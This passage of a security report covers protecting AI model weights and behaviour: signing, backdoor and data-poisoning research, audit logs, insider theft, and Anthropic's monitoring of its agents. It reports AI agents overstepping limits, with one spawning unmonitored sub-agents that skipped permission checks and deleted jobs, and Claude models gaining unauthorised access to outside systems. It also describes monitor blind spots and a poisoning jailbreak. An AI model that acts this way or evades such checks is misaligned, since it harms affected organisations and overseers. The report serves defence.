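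It can sign the weights too. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation. A program computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the model, including the weights and configuration files, and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest. The developer then signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can run the check:

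accept the model only if the signature on the manifest is valid, and every file's hash now = its hash in the manifest

If an attacker alters a single weight, the model's hash no longer matches the one in the signed manifest. The attacker could write a new manifest but couldn't sign it without the private key. Signing is most useful when a model passes from one team to another. OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a model generally isn't the one that deploys it.

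A signature check covers only the weights file, and only at the moment the check runs. Software that later takes control of a server might change the copy of the weights in the chips' memory while leaving the signed file on the disk intact. A developer should therefore verify the weights each time a server loads them, and combine the signature with confidential computing or repeated memory checks.

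### What a signature on a model proves

A tiny spam filter shows the limits of signing. It scores each email using three weights and blocks anything that scores above 3:

score = 2 × number of links + 1 × number of exclamation marks − 20 × number of times "bluebird" appears

An email with five links and four exclamation marks scores 14, so the filter blocks it. If the sender adds the word "bluebird", the score falls to −6 and the email gets through. A spammer caused this by planting training examples that all contained "bluebird" and were labelled as honest mail. The developer tested the filter on 1,000 ordinary emails, none of which contained the word, and signed the file.

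| History of the file | Does the signature check pass? | Does "bluebird" let spam through? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training, no change since signing | Yes | No |
| Poisoned training, no change since signing | Yes | Yes |
| Clean training, altered after signing | No | Yes |

Checking the developer's signature reveals whether a spammer has edited the finished file, but not whether one tampered with the data before training, because the resulting bad weight was already in the file when the developer signed it.

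Other records can fill part of the gap. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by ralphbean on GitHub, distinguishes the signature from a SLSA record of how the model was built and from a bill of materials, which lists the model's components and training datasets. With such a list, the filter's developer would at least know which dataset to inspect. Maruseac and colleagues said standard fields for training data sources were still to come.

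### Changes that no reviewer can read

In a model with only three weights, a reviewer would notice the −20 and ask about it. A 2-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight has a trillion weights, and reading them at one per second would take about 32,000 years. The weights also have no labels such as "bluebird". The model's knowledge is spread across many weights, each of which contributes to many behaviours.

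Comparing two versions of a model's weights doesn't expose unauthorized changes the way it does with code. An engineer's change to a program may affect three lines, so any other difference is suspicious. A training run legitimately changes almost every weight, and the developer has no list of the correct new values. The developer can hash each checkpoint as soon as it is saved to detect later changes, but can't know the correct hash before training produces the weights.

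Some changes to weights can be properly validated. Copying a file shouldn't change its hash. Rounding the weights to 4 bits produces a new hash, but a second team can repeat the conversion on another machine and, if the method is deterministic, should get an identical file. Developers should require this check for every conversion, since it takes few resources and gives an attacker little opportunity to tamper with the weights.

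Repeating the training itself is much harder. It could double the cost of the company's most expensive activity, and small differences in the order of calculations on thousands of chips can produce slightly different weights. A developer could instead repeat short stretches between checkpoints and see whether the results roughly agree. If it divided a run into 1,000 stretches and repeated ten at random, it would have a 1 percent chance of picking the one stretch in which somebody had edited the weights. It would also have to tolerate small discrepancies, and an attacker could try to make an edit small enough to pass as one. If the data was poisoned, repeating the training would reproduce the backdoor.

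That leaves testing the model's behaviour, the nearest equivalent to counting the cash. Unlike the bank's rule, which covers every dollar in the drawer, a test covers only the prompts somebody thought to try. If a trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

### Searching for hidden behaviours

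Researchers study this problem by planting hidden behaviours in models and then trying to find or remove them. In the best-known experiment, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents". *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes these models as behaving helpfully during evaluation but harmfully in a different context, for example when the instructions mentioned a particular year. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

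Detection has improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. Among models trained to give one fixed output, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It did less well when the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which can take many forms, but still found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. These results are good, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since zero false alarms would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 10 or 20 percent. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, probably far fewer than a frontier model has.

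Part of a backdoor's trigger can sometimes be identified from a model's weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked the tokens in the vocabulary using a statistic computed from fine-tuned weights. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the rule before building the trigger designs used to test it, which makes the result more convincing. But the rule failed against attackers who trained their models to evade it. In all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but other tokens scored higher elsewhere, and Khilar had no fix for this.

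A search can also help without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model that repeats a hateful sentence whenever a prompt starts with the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars. The method put phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of suspected triggers. None of them set off the behaviour, but an investigator who saw them would know to test related words.

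Another approach is to catch harmful behaviour as it starts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity that distinguished imminent harmful behaviour from normal operation in sleeper agents. The tests scored above 99 percent, where guessing would score 50. The paper also describes a specialised form of training that removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training, without requiring the defender to know the trigger. Both results come from models with deliberately planted behaviours, so they don't show how well the methods would work on a backdoor designed to defeat them.

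The way an attacker trains a hidden behaviour into a model greatly affects how easily an audit can expose it. In *AuditBench*, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with various tools. Models that had learned their behaviour from made-up documents were easier to expose than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and extra training against confessing made exposure even harder. Some tools that did well when tested alone didn't help the agent much. A developer should therefore test its whole auditing process on planted examples instead of adding up the tools' published success rates.

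The hardest case may be a secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with narrow versions of this behaviour. The loyalty persisted when poisoned examples made up only about 3 percent of the training data, and auditing the models with a fixed set of questions was ineffective. Monitoring the dataset became less effective as the poisoned share fell.

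A behavioural check on weights is therefore useful but much weaker than the bank's. If a scan finds a backdoor, the developer has good reason to stop the release, but a clean scan rules out only the clumsier attacks. The developer has to get the rest of its confidence from controlling what went into the training.

### How few documents it takes

Training data is the hardest input to control because so many people can contribute to it. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, even as models and their training datasets grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models safer. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute,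 trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size. The largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, and this made almost no difference. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the 13-billion-weight model, trained on 260 billion tokens, their share was:

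250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

In an earlier experiment, the attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the data. For this model, that would have meant planting about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Spot checks would almost certainly miss documents this rare. If clean documents average 1,000 tokens, the training data contains about 260 million of them, and a team that reads 10,000 at random has a 1 percent chance of seeing any of the 250.

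The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger appeared. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected it. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from contractors, so one dishonest contractor might be able to supply enough poisoned examples.

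The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could take over a frontier chatbot with 250 web pages. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might need more examples. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

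Later work suggests the type of poison matters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested text that an attacker could post in public discussions to make a model favour one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million weights, poisoning 0.1 percent of the tokens raised the preference for the attacker's choice from 55 to 74 percent. Training the model to follow instructions removed about 60 percent of this effect, and more than 85 percent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights.

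This result is more encouraging than the gibberish experiment, but the two are compatible. A general preference affects many ordinary answers, so later training has plenty of chances to correct it. A rare trigger may never come up in that training, which would leave the backdoor intact. Even the larger models here were tiny by current standards.

Poisoning can also make a model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models how performance on clean text declines as the corrupted share of the training data grows. The relationship changes with the model's size and training length, so a developer can't safely assume that a level of corruption that is tolerable in a small, short run will be tolerable in a large one.

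There is at least one claimed attack outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then use the text to bypass the model's safeguards. One person did this openly and with few resources, which suggests that the filters of the time were weak.

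### Provenance, staging and screening

A provenance record for training data lists where each file came from, when the developer collected it, what filters it passed and which training runs used it. If the record also includes a hash of each file taken at collection, the developer can check whether anyone has altered the file since. The hash can't show whether the file was already poisoned when the developer downloaded it, because it only detects later changes.

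The record is most useful after somebody discovers an attack. If investigators trace 250 poisoned documents to one website, the developer can look up every model trained on that site and find the last checkpoint saved before the documents entered each training run. Without the record, it would have to suspect all of its models. Companies that fine-tune another company's model need the same information about the original but often don't have it.

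The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires everything that arrives from outside to enter a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automatic screening checks any material a model might read, including text, code, images and configuration files, for poisoned or otherwise hostile content. Data that passes can move to the internal systems, and data that fails goes into quarantine. People review what the screening has flagged or couldn't process, either all of it or a sample large enough to judge how well the screening works.

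This is close to Clark and Wilson's rule that a procedure must either validate an untrusted input or reject it. It also gives the developer a single entry point to monitor. But the draft acknowledges that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem. The rules for human review don't solve this problem, because reviewers get the material that looks suspicious, and a skilled attacker will write poison that doesn't look suspicious.

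The standard does better against direct tampering. It allows only signed code in the weight enclaves and bans writing or trying out code interactively there, so an engineer who wanted to edit the weights would have to get a program to do it through testing and signing. If a developer achieved all this, poisoned data would probably be the easiest remaining way to change its models, so the developer should direct its integrity research money toward preventing data poisoning.

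### A changed prompt and unchanged weights

A model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the written instructions that the developer's software adds to each conversation. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, the company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

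On xAI's account, nobody had changed the weights, so a signature check on the weight file would have passed throughout the incident, and a scan for backdoors would have found nothing new. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* reported that xAI's code review for prompt changes should have caught the employee's change, but the change had bypassed it. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident, in February.

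The company promised to make it impossible for employees to change the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. Both measures are sensible. Unlike most parts of an AI system, a prompt suits ordinary change control almost perfectly, because it is short, written in plain language and easy to compare with the previous version. Publication lets outsiders compare versions too, although they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

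A developer can enforce the review by adding the prompt to the signed manifest alongside the weights and configuring servers to reject any prompt without a valid signature. The people who write prompts should not hold the signing key. In an emergency, staff could restore the last approved version without waiting for a new review, so the rule would rarely prevent a quick repair.

Review can't settle whether an approved change is a good one. In July 2025, xAI itself gave Grok new instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the answers that followed. Biba would not have counted this as a loss of integrity, because he defined integrity as keeping to a set standard, whatever the standard's quality. His rules therefore protect a system from everyone except the people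 entitled to decide what it should do. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that developers apply strict access controls to the training process even for executives. Those controls would prevent an executive from secretly changing a model alone, but the company could still openly decide to change it.

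## Audit logs: what they record, deter and miss

Rules about who may read or change a model's weights can't stop someone with permission from misusing it. A nurse who is allowed to open every patient's file on her ward could use that access to snoop on a neighbour being treated there. An engineer who is allowed to load a model's weights could plan to misuse them, and a password check wouldn't detect that. Organisations deal with this partly by keeping an audit log, which is a record of each access and change.

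An audit log deters misuse only if people believe that somebody reads it. It helps staff detect misuse in time to stop it only if somebody reads it quickly. Investigators can use it to reconstruct events months later, provided that the entries are complete and nobody has altered them. For model weights, quick detection matters most, because an investigation can't bring back a stolen copy.

### What an entry records

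The audit section of NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue requires each log entry to record the type of event, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the people or data involved. The table shows two invented entries.

| Field | A nurse opens a file | An engineer starts a job that loads a model |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Read a patient's record | Read a weight file |
| Time | 14:02:11 | 14:02:11 |
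| Place | Ward computer 12 | Server group 7 |
| Source | Records program | Job scheduler |
| Outcome | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who and what | Nurse's account, patient 40318 | Engineer's account, model version 9 |

The two entries look much the same, but the nurse's covers most of what an investigator would want to know, because she can misuse the file just by reading it. The engineer's entry records only the start of a job that may run for weeks. An investigator would need other logs, such as network traffic logs, to find out whether the job answered customers' questions or copied the weights. If an AI agent had started the job through the engineer's account, the entry would be identical, which is another reason to give agents their own accounts.

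HIPAA is much vaguer than NIST. Its audit-controls standard requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic patient data, but doesn't specify which events to log. Another part of the rule requires hospitals to review their logs regularly, but doesn't specify how often.

Under NIST's catalogue, an organisation has to choose which events to log, time-stamp them, set aside enough storage, review the entries on a schedule and alert somebody when logging fails. An optional NIST measure shuts down or restricts a sensitive system whenever it can't keep a log. Few hospitals could accept that, since a full disk might lock doctors out of their patients' files. An AI developer could more easily refuse new requests for weights until logging resumed.

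### Logs that administrators can't edit

An administrator often has the most power to misuse a system, and on an ordinary computer she can also delete the log entries that would expose her. An outsider who takes over her account can do the same. Even an honest administrator benefits from a log she can't edit, because nobody can then accuse her of changing it.

NIST requires organisations to protect logs against unauthorised changes and deletion. Its stricter options include sending entries to a separate machine, requiring two people to approve a deletion, and writing to media that nobody can overwrite. RAND's SL4 measures include hardware protection for logs, so that an attacker who controls the software still can't rewrite them.

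Cryptography can also reveal changes. The system computes a hash of each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose a log has 10,000 entries and somebody alters number 500. Its hash changes, and so does every later one. An administrator who controls the machine could recompute all 9,501 hashes, so the system has to keep sending the latest hash to a computer she doesn't control. If it does this every minute, she can secretly rewrite at most the last minute of the log.

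These methods protect only entries already in the log. They can't reveal that an entry was false when the system wrote it, or that the system failed to record an event.

### Warning employees who snoop

Hospitals offer some of the best evidence on whether logs change people's behaviour. The Hospitalist reported that the head of the US office that enforces HIPAA called staff snooping "a recurring issue across the health care industry". HIPAA Journal describes several cases in which employees were able to open the files of thousands of patients over several years because nobody spotted them promptly.

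In 2022, *JAMA Network Open* published a trial of email warnings to hospital employees who had opened the files of patients they weren't treating. Veeva's *The effectiveness of email alerting on reducing employees unauthorized access*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the design. Between January and July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 such employees. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them on the night of the access and sent nothing to the other 225.

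*How email warnings can stop snooping hospital employees*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 4 of the 219 employees warned by email (about 2 percent) offended again, compared with 90 of the 225 who received no warning (40 percent). At those rates, every two or three emails prevented one employee from offending again.

The trial's registration says that the hospital chose the warned employees at random, but the published title calls the trial "nonrandomized", so the two groups may have differed from the start. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access* lists the lead sponsor as Protenus, which sells monitoring software to hospitals, and Protenus' *On the spot intervention 95% effective in reducing healthcare employees* names the company's chief executive as one of the three authors. Still, a modest imbalance between the groups probably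 couldn't explain a gap as wide as the one between 2 and 40 percent.

The trial counted only the snooping that the software caught, so it doesn't show how much the software missed. It also didn't test whether a log discourages people from snooping in the first place. However, the hospital was logging the unwarned employees too, and 40 percent of them snooped again. The log seems to have had little effect on employees until somebody told them what was in it.

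An AI developer could send similar messages to staff who load weights without an obvious need. This would probably work on curious or careless people. It would do much less to stop an engineer who wants to steal a model, because he needs to succeed only once and the message might arrive after he had finished.

### Looking for the reason behind an access

The hospital in the trial could warn people only because it had some way to tell which accesses were improper. A log entry doesn't usually include the reason for the access. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre of the University of Michigan suggested that a program could often find the reason elsewhere in the hospital's database.

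If Dr Dave opens Alice's file, the program searches for something that connects them, such as an appointment. It finds the common kinds of connection in the data, so an administrator doesn't have to write a rule for each one. It also identifies which employees tend to work together, since a nurse may have good reason to open the file of a patient who has an appointment with a doctor on her team. Fabbri and LeFevre could explain more than 94 percent of accesses in data from Michigan's health system.

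That is a good result, but a hospital with a million record views a day could still have almost 60,000 without an explanation. Most of those would be innocent views that the database lacked the right entry to explain. The method is therefore more useful for dismissing alerts from another system, or for answering a patient who asks why a stranger opened her file.

An explanation also shows only that a proper reason for opening a file existed, not that the user acted on it. A doctor who is due to see his neighbour on Friday may open the neighbour's file on Monday out of curiosity, and the appointment would explain that access as well as Friday's.

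An AI developer can apply the same idea more strictly because it plans most uses of its weights in advance. Each server that loads a model should be running a job from the scheduler, and each job should belong to an approved deployment or experiment. If a server loads the weights without a matching job, the developer should investigate immediately. A hospital can't set such a rule because its staff need records in emergencies, which can't be scheduled. The rule would still miss a thief who used a stolen account to start an ordinary-looking job, so the developer would have to check both that the job existed and who approved it.

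### How many alerts people can review

Even a very accurate detection system produces many false alarms if it examines enough events. Suppose that a hospital's software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest record views. With a million views a day, it would raise 1,000 false alerts daily. The proportion of alerts that are real also depends on how common misuse is:

share of alerts that are real = *sd* ÷ (*sd* + *nf*)

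Here *s* is the number of improper views, *d* is the share of them that the software flags, *n* is the number of honest views, and *f* is the false-alarm rate. If 20 views a day are improper and the software flags 80 percent of them, it raises about 1,016 alerts a day, of which 16 are real. An investigator would have to check more than 60 alerts, on average, to find one improper view.

Far fewer people ask for a model's weights. The table compares the hospital with an imaginary AI laboratory that receives 30 human requests a day and has 1,000 servers. Each server loads the weights once a day and then reads them 20 times a second to produce answers. An investigator spends ten minutes on each case.

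| Event | Number per day | False alerts at 0.1% | Hours to review every alert | Hours to review every event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital record views | 1 million | 1,000 | 170 | 170,000 |
| Human requests for weights | 30 | 0.03 | Almost none | 5 |
| Servers loading weights | 1,000 | 1 | Under 1 | 170 |
| Servers reading weights from memory | 1.7 billion | 1.7 million | 290,000 | 290 million |

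One person could review a day's 30 human requests in five hours, so the laboratory wouldn't need detection software for them. The hospital would need about 21 people working eight-hour days just to clear its alerts. For human access, logging may therefore suit weights better than it suits the records it was designed for. But the reviewer would see thousands of honest requests a year and may stop reading them carefully, as people do when they approve requests.

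A developer could log each time a server loads the model weights and investigate any unusual loads. Logging every read from memory would be uninformative, because a compromised server reads the weights in the same way as a normal one. A compromised server differs in what it sends out and where, so the developer should log the volume and destination of each server's outgoing data and compare them with the work the server is supposed to be doing.

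Developers may also become able to check the outgoing data. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, and that it now signs all its internal token traffic. The signatures had already revealed one rare, harmless glitch. The company says it aims to protect the integrity of the outputs, but the same check might also help against theft, since stolen weights disguised as answers would presumably fail it.

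### What Anthropic's monitors read

Some developers now use AI models to review records of other AI models' actions. Anthropic's system shows how hard it is to reduce false alarms without also discarding real ones. Two versions of Claude monitor the work of the company's internal agents. A further stage removes likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases each week.

That further stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, as thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report. But in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems the monitors had found. This may be a reasonable trade, since without that stage there would be 185 times as many cases, or more than 9,000 a week. Still, a quiet week is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

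The monitors also check only a sample of some traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* puts the share at 25 percent for potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents, and at 0.2 percent for other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If the system picks each request independently at the lower rate, there is about a 4 percent chance that it checks any of an agent's 20 harmful requests. The chance reaches 50 percent at about 350 requests.

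A developer should examine every action that touches the weights, because a theft might involve only a few requests and a sample could easily miss them. The developer can sample everything else. A small share of the traffic is enough to learn how models usually behave, since it can be used to estimate how often a common fault occurs.

A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March testing Anthropic's monitoring for weaknesses. The tester found several new ones, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic already knew of worse ones, according to thezvi's commentary. The company has kept the details of its most serious weaknesses out of the public report.

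### Linwei Ding's uploads

Reviewing a log late can be almost as bad as not reviewing it. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

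According to the original indictment, Google searched the history of Ding's network activity at the end of that month, after learning that he had presented himself to investors as the head of a Chinese company. Google found the uploads about 19 months after the first one. Its records were good enough to reconstruct what he had taken, but a tip about his outside work prompted the search.

Ding took documents rather than model weights. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets about how Google designs its AI chips and organises them into supercomputers. Two thousand pages is very little data for a company like Google. Copying a multi-terabyte model would leave a much larger trace, so Google's delay in noticing is probably a poor guide to how long such a theft would go undetected.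 But even a few weeks could be too long, depending on how quickly the thief could get the copy out.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20, the judge threw out all the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

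Each of those counts carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. He must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the US State Department sanctioned his company and several investment entities linked to it. He was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

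This is one case, and a court might well punish the theft of a frontier model more severely. But a log deters people only through the consequences they face once someone reads it. A hospital clerk who snoops on a neighbour gains very little and could lose her job, while an engineer with a buyer for a model could gain a fortune and might be abroad before anyone reads the log.

### What a late discovery is worth

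The hospital trial shows why detecting misuse of records is useful even when it comes late. People who snoop tend to do it again, and each time they open another patient's file they harm that patient too, so an email sent after the first offence can prevent most of the damage. Late detection may be less useful for model weights, because the first offence could cause the whole loss.

A developer would still benefit from discovering a completed theft. It could close the route before the thief came back for the next model. It could tell the government which model had been stolen, and biosecurity officials might prepare differently if they knew that somebody could run it without safeguards. A good log could also show that a suspected theft had failed partway through, which would avoid a false alarm. These benefits all depend on a record of how much data left the developer's systems.

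### A safeguard and its log switched off together

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its human feedback platforms without the filters meant to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. On these platforms, contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without checks that could stop a determined attacker.

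The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the log of what the filters would have flagged. A log with no entries usually suggests that nothing is wrong, so the failure went unnoticed for eleven months.

Anthropic could partly reconstruct what happened because it had also kept the conversations. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

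The result is reassuring, provided the model flagged the right conversations. But Anthropic said the episode made it think it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. It also raised its February estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

A developer could easily make the same mistake with model weights, though none were involved in this case. If one setting controls both an egress limit and the alarm for exceeding it, an engineer who turns off the limit for an authorised copy also turns off the alarm. The program that writes the log should therefore run separately from the control it monitors, and changing either one should create a log entry that somebody else reviews.

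NIST's requirement to send an alert when logging fails might not have helped, because the logging hadn't crashed; somebody had configured it not to record flags. Comparing the number of entries with the number expected would have been more likely to reveal the problem. Red-teamers were trying to trigger the filters all year, so a working log would probably have contained hundreds of flags. An automatic warning after a month with none might have exposed the problem before the end of summer 2025. The developer could also send a harmless test request every day and confirm that it appears in the log.

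### An agent that left no record

The second gap in Anthropic's records came from an exemption. The company didn't log one employee's use of AI, and that employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and ran without monitoring. One of them deleted many other jobs.

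Staff found out because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because it has no record. A mistake would call for better instructions and narrower permissions, but destroying other people's work on purpose would cast doubt on every copy of that model.

A theft would have been harder to notice. The owner of a deleted job notices that it is gone, but copying a file leaves the original in place. If the unmonitored agents had copied something, Anthropic might have had no reason to investigate.

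Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. In August, its monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all activity on the most sensitive computers. By the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that the company had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

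A developer could make logging a condition of access to model weights. The system would release the decryption key only after checking that a working log existed for both the person and the agent. Nobody would need an exemption for convenience, and old instructions couldn't create one.

### Transcripts that nobody had read

Even a complete record is of little use until somebody searches it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude might have been able to reach the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that its search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

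Rep. Casar, a US congressman, noted in a letter that the earliest incident disclosed to him had gone undetected for about three months. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too strong, since Anthropic was expanding its monitoring anyway, but the timing supports him.

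Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts so that it could disclose any incidents quickly. An AI agent makes it practical to search records on this scale, but it can only search the records it is given. The transcripts were missing because the inventory was incomplete. The company's February report had a similar gap, since it hadn't considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. A developer that wants to rely on AI reviewers should first list every system that can access the weights and confirm that each one sends its entries to the log.

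### Reviewing data before it leaves

The other two SL4 remedies on RAND's list are meant to catch a theft while it can still be stopped. One is to review data before releasing it. If an engineer asks to send a file out of the protected environment, the system holds the file until a reviewer has checked it, so the developer no longer has to detect a theft before the copying finishes.

Having a person review each file before release causes little disruption when people make 30 requests a day. If a file waits two hours, the researcher can usually do something else. A public chatbot's customers can't wait that long, so an automatic filter has to check the chatbot's answers. Encryption can hide weights from both a human reviewer and a filter, so the reviewer should refuse to release any file they can't open.

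The second remedy is anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when activity departs from it. For example, it would raise an alarm if a server that usually sends out 40 megabytes an hour suddenly sent 400. Servers are in some ways easier to model than nurses, who change wards, cover for colleagues and respond to emergencies. But an AI developer keeps launching models and rearranging its computers, and each change can look like an attack until the software has adjusted. If staff respond by loosening the thresholds, a thief who works slowly can take more data without triggering an alarm.

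Anthropic wants to combine many of these measures. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of January 1, 2027 for reaching an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central records of all its critical AI development and has AI analyse them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. This would address the problem of employees whose activity isn't logged, provided the company defines "critical" broadly enough.

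A central log would itself be worth stealing, because it would contain code, experimental results and conversations between staff and their AI agents. Somebody who copied it might learn how to build the next model without obtaining the current model's weights. Under the high-water mark rule, the log needs the same label as its most sensitive contents. Investigators could search it through a narrow interface that returns only the entries relevant to a case, and the system should log their searches too.

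## Retention and deletion of records, weights and logs

Keeping logs for longer can help investigators, but it also increases the amount of data a thief could take. The same trade-off applies to patient files and model checkpoints. Some laws require an organisation to keep a record for a minimum period, others require it to delete the record once it has no further use, and both kinds can apply to the same file.

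### Duties to keep and duties to delete

*Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* (2020), an HHS regulation under HIPAA, requires hospitals to keep their security documentation for six years from the date it was created or was last in effect, whichever is later. A hospital that wrote an access policy in 2020 and replaced it in 2026 must keep the old version until 2032. The rule doesn't cover patients' charts, although people often think it does, according to Censinet. State laws mostly set the retention periods for charts.

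A lawsuit can extend any of these periods. An organisation that expects one has to stop deleting possible evidence (a "legal hold"). In May 2025, a US judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The duty to save new conversations ended that September.

The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires. The law doesn't set a fixed period, so each organisation has to choose one and justify it. People can also ask for their data to be erased. An organisation may refuse if EU or member state law obliges it to keep the data, but an American court order doesn't automatically count as such an obligation.

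These rules mostly concern documents and personal data, so a developer has more freedom to decide how long it keeps weights. It still has to make sure that no copies of deleted weights remain.

### Destroying the data or its key

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of its location, and the contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them. The standard US guidance on removing data more thoroughly is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), known as SP 800-88. Its July 2025 draft described three methods.

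| Method | How it works | Whom it should defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Software overwrites the data through the device's ordinary commands | Someone with simple recovery tools |
| Purge | Special commands or physical treatment remove the data, and the device may still work | A state-of-the-art laboratory |
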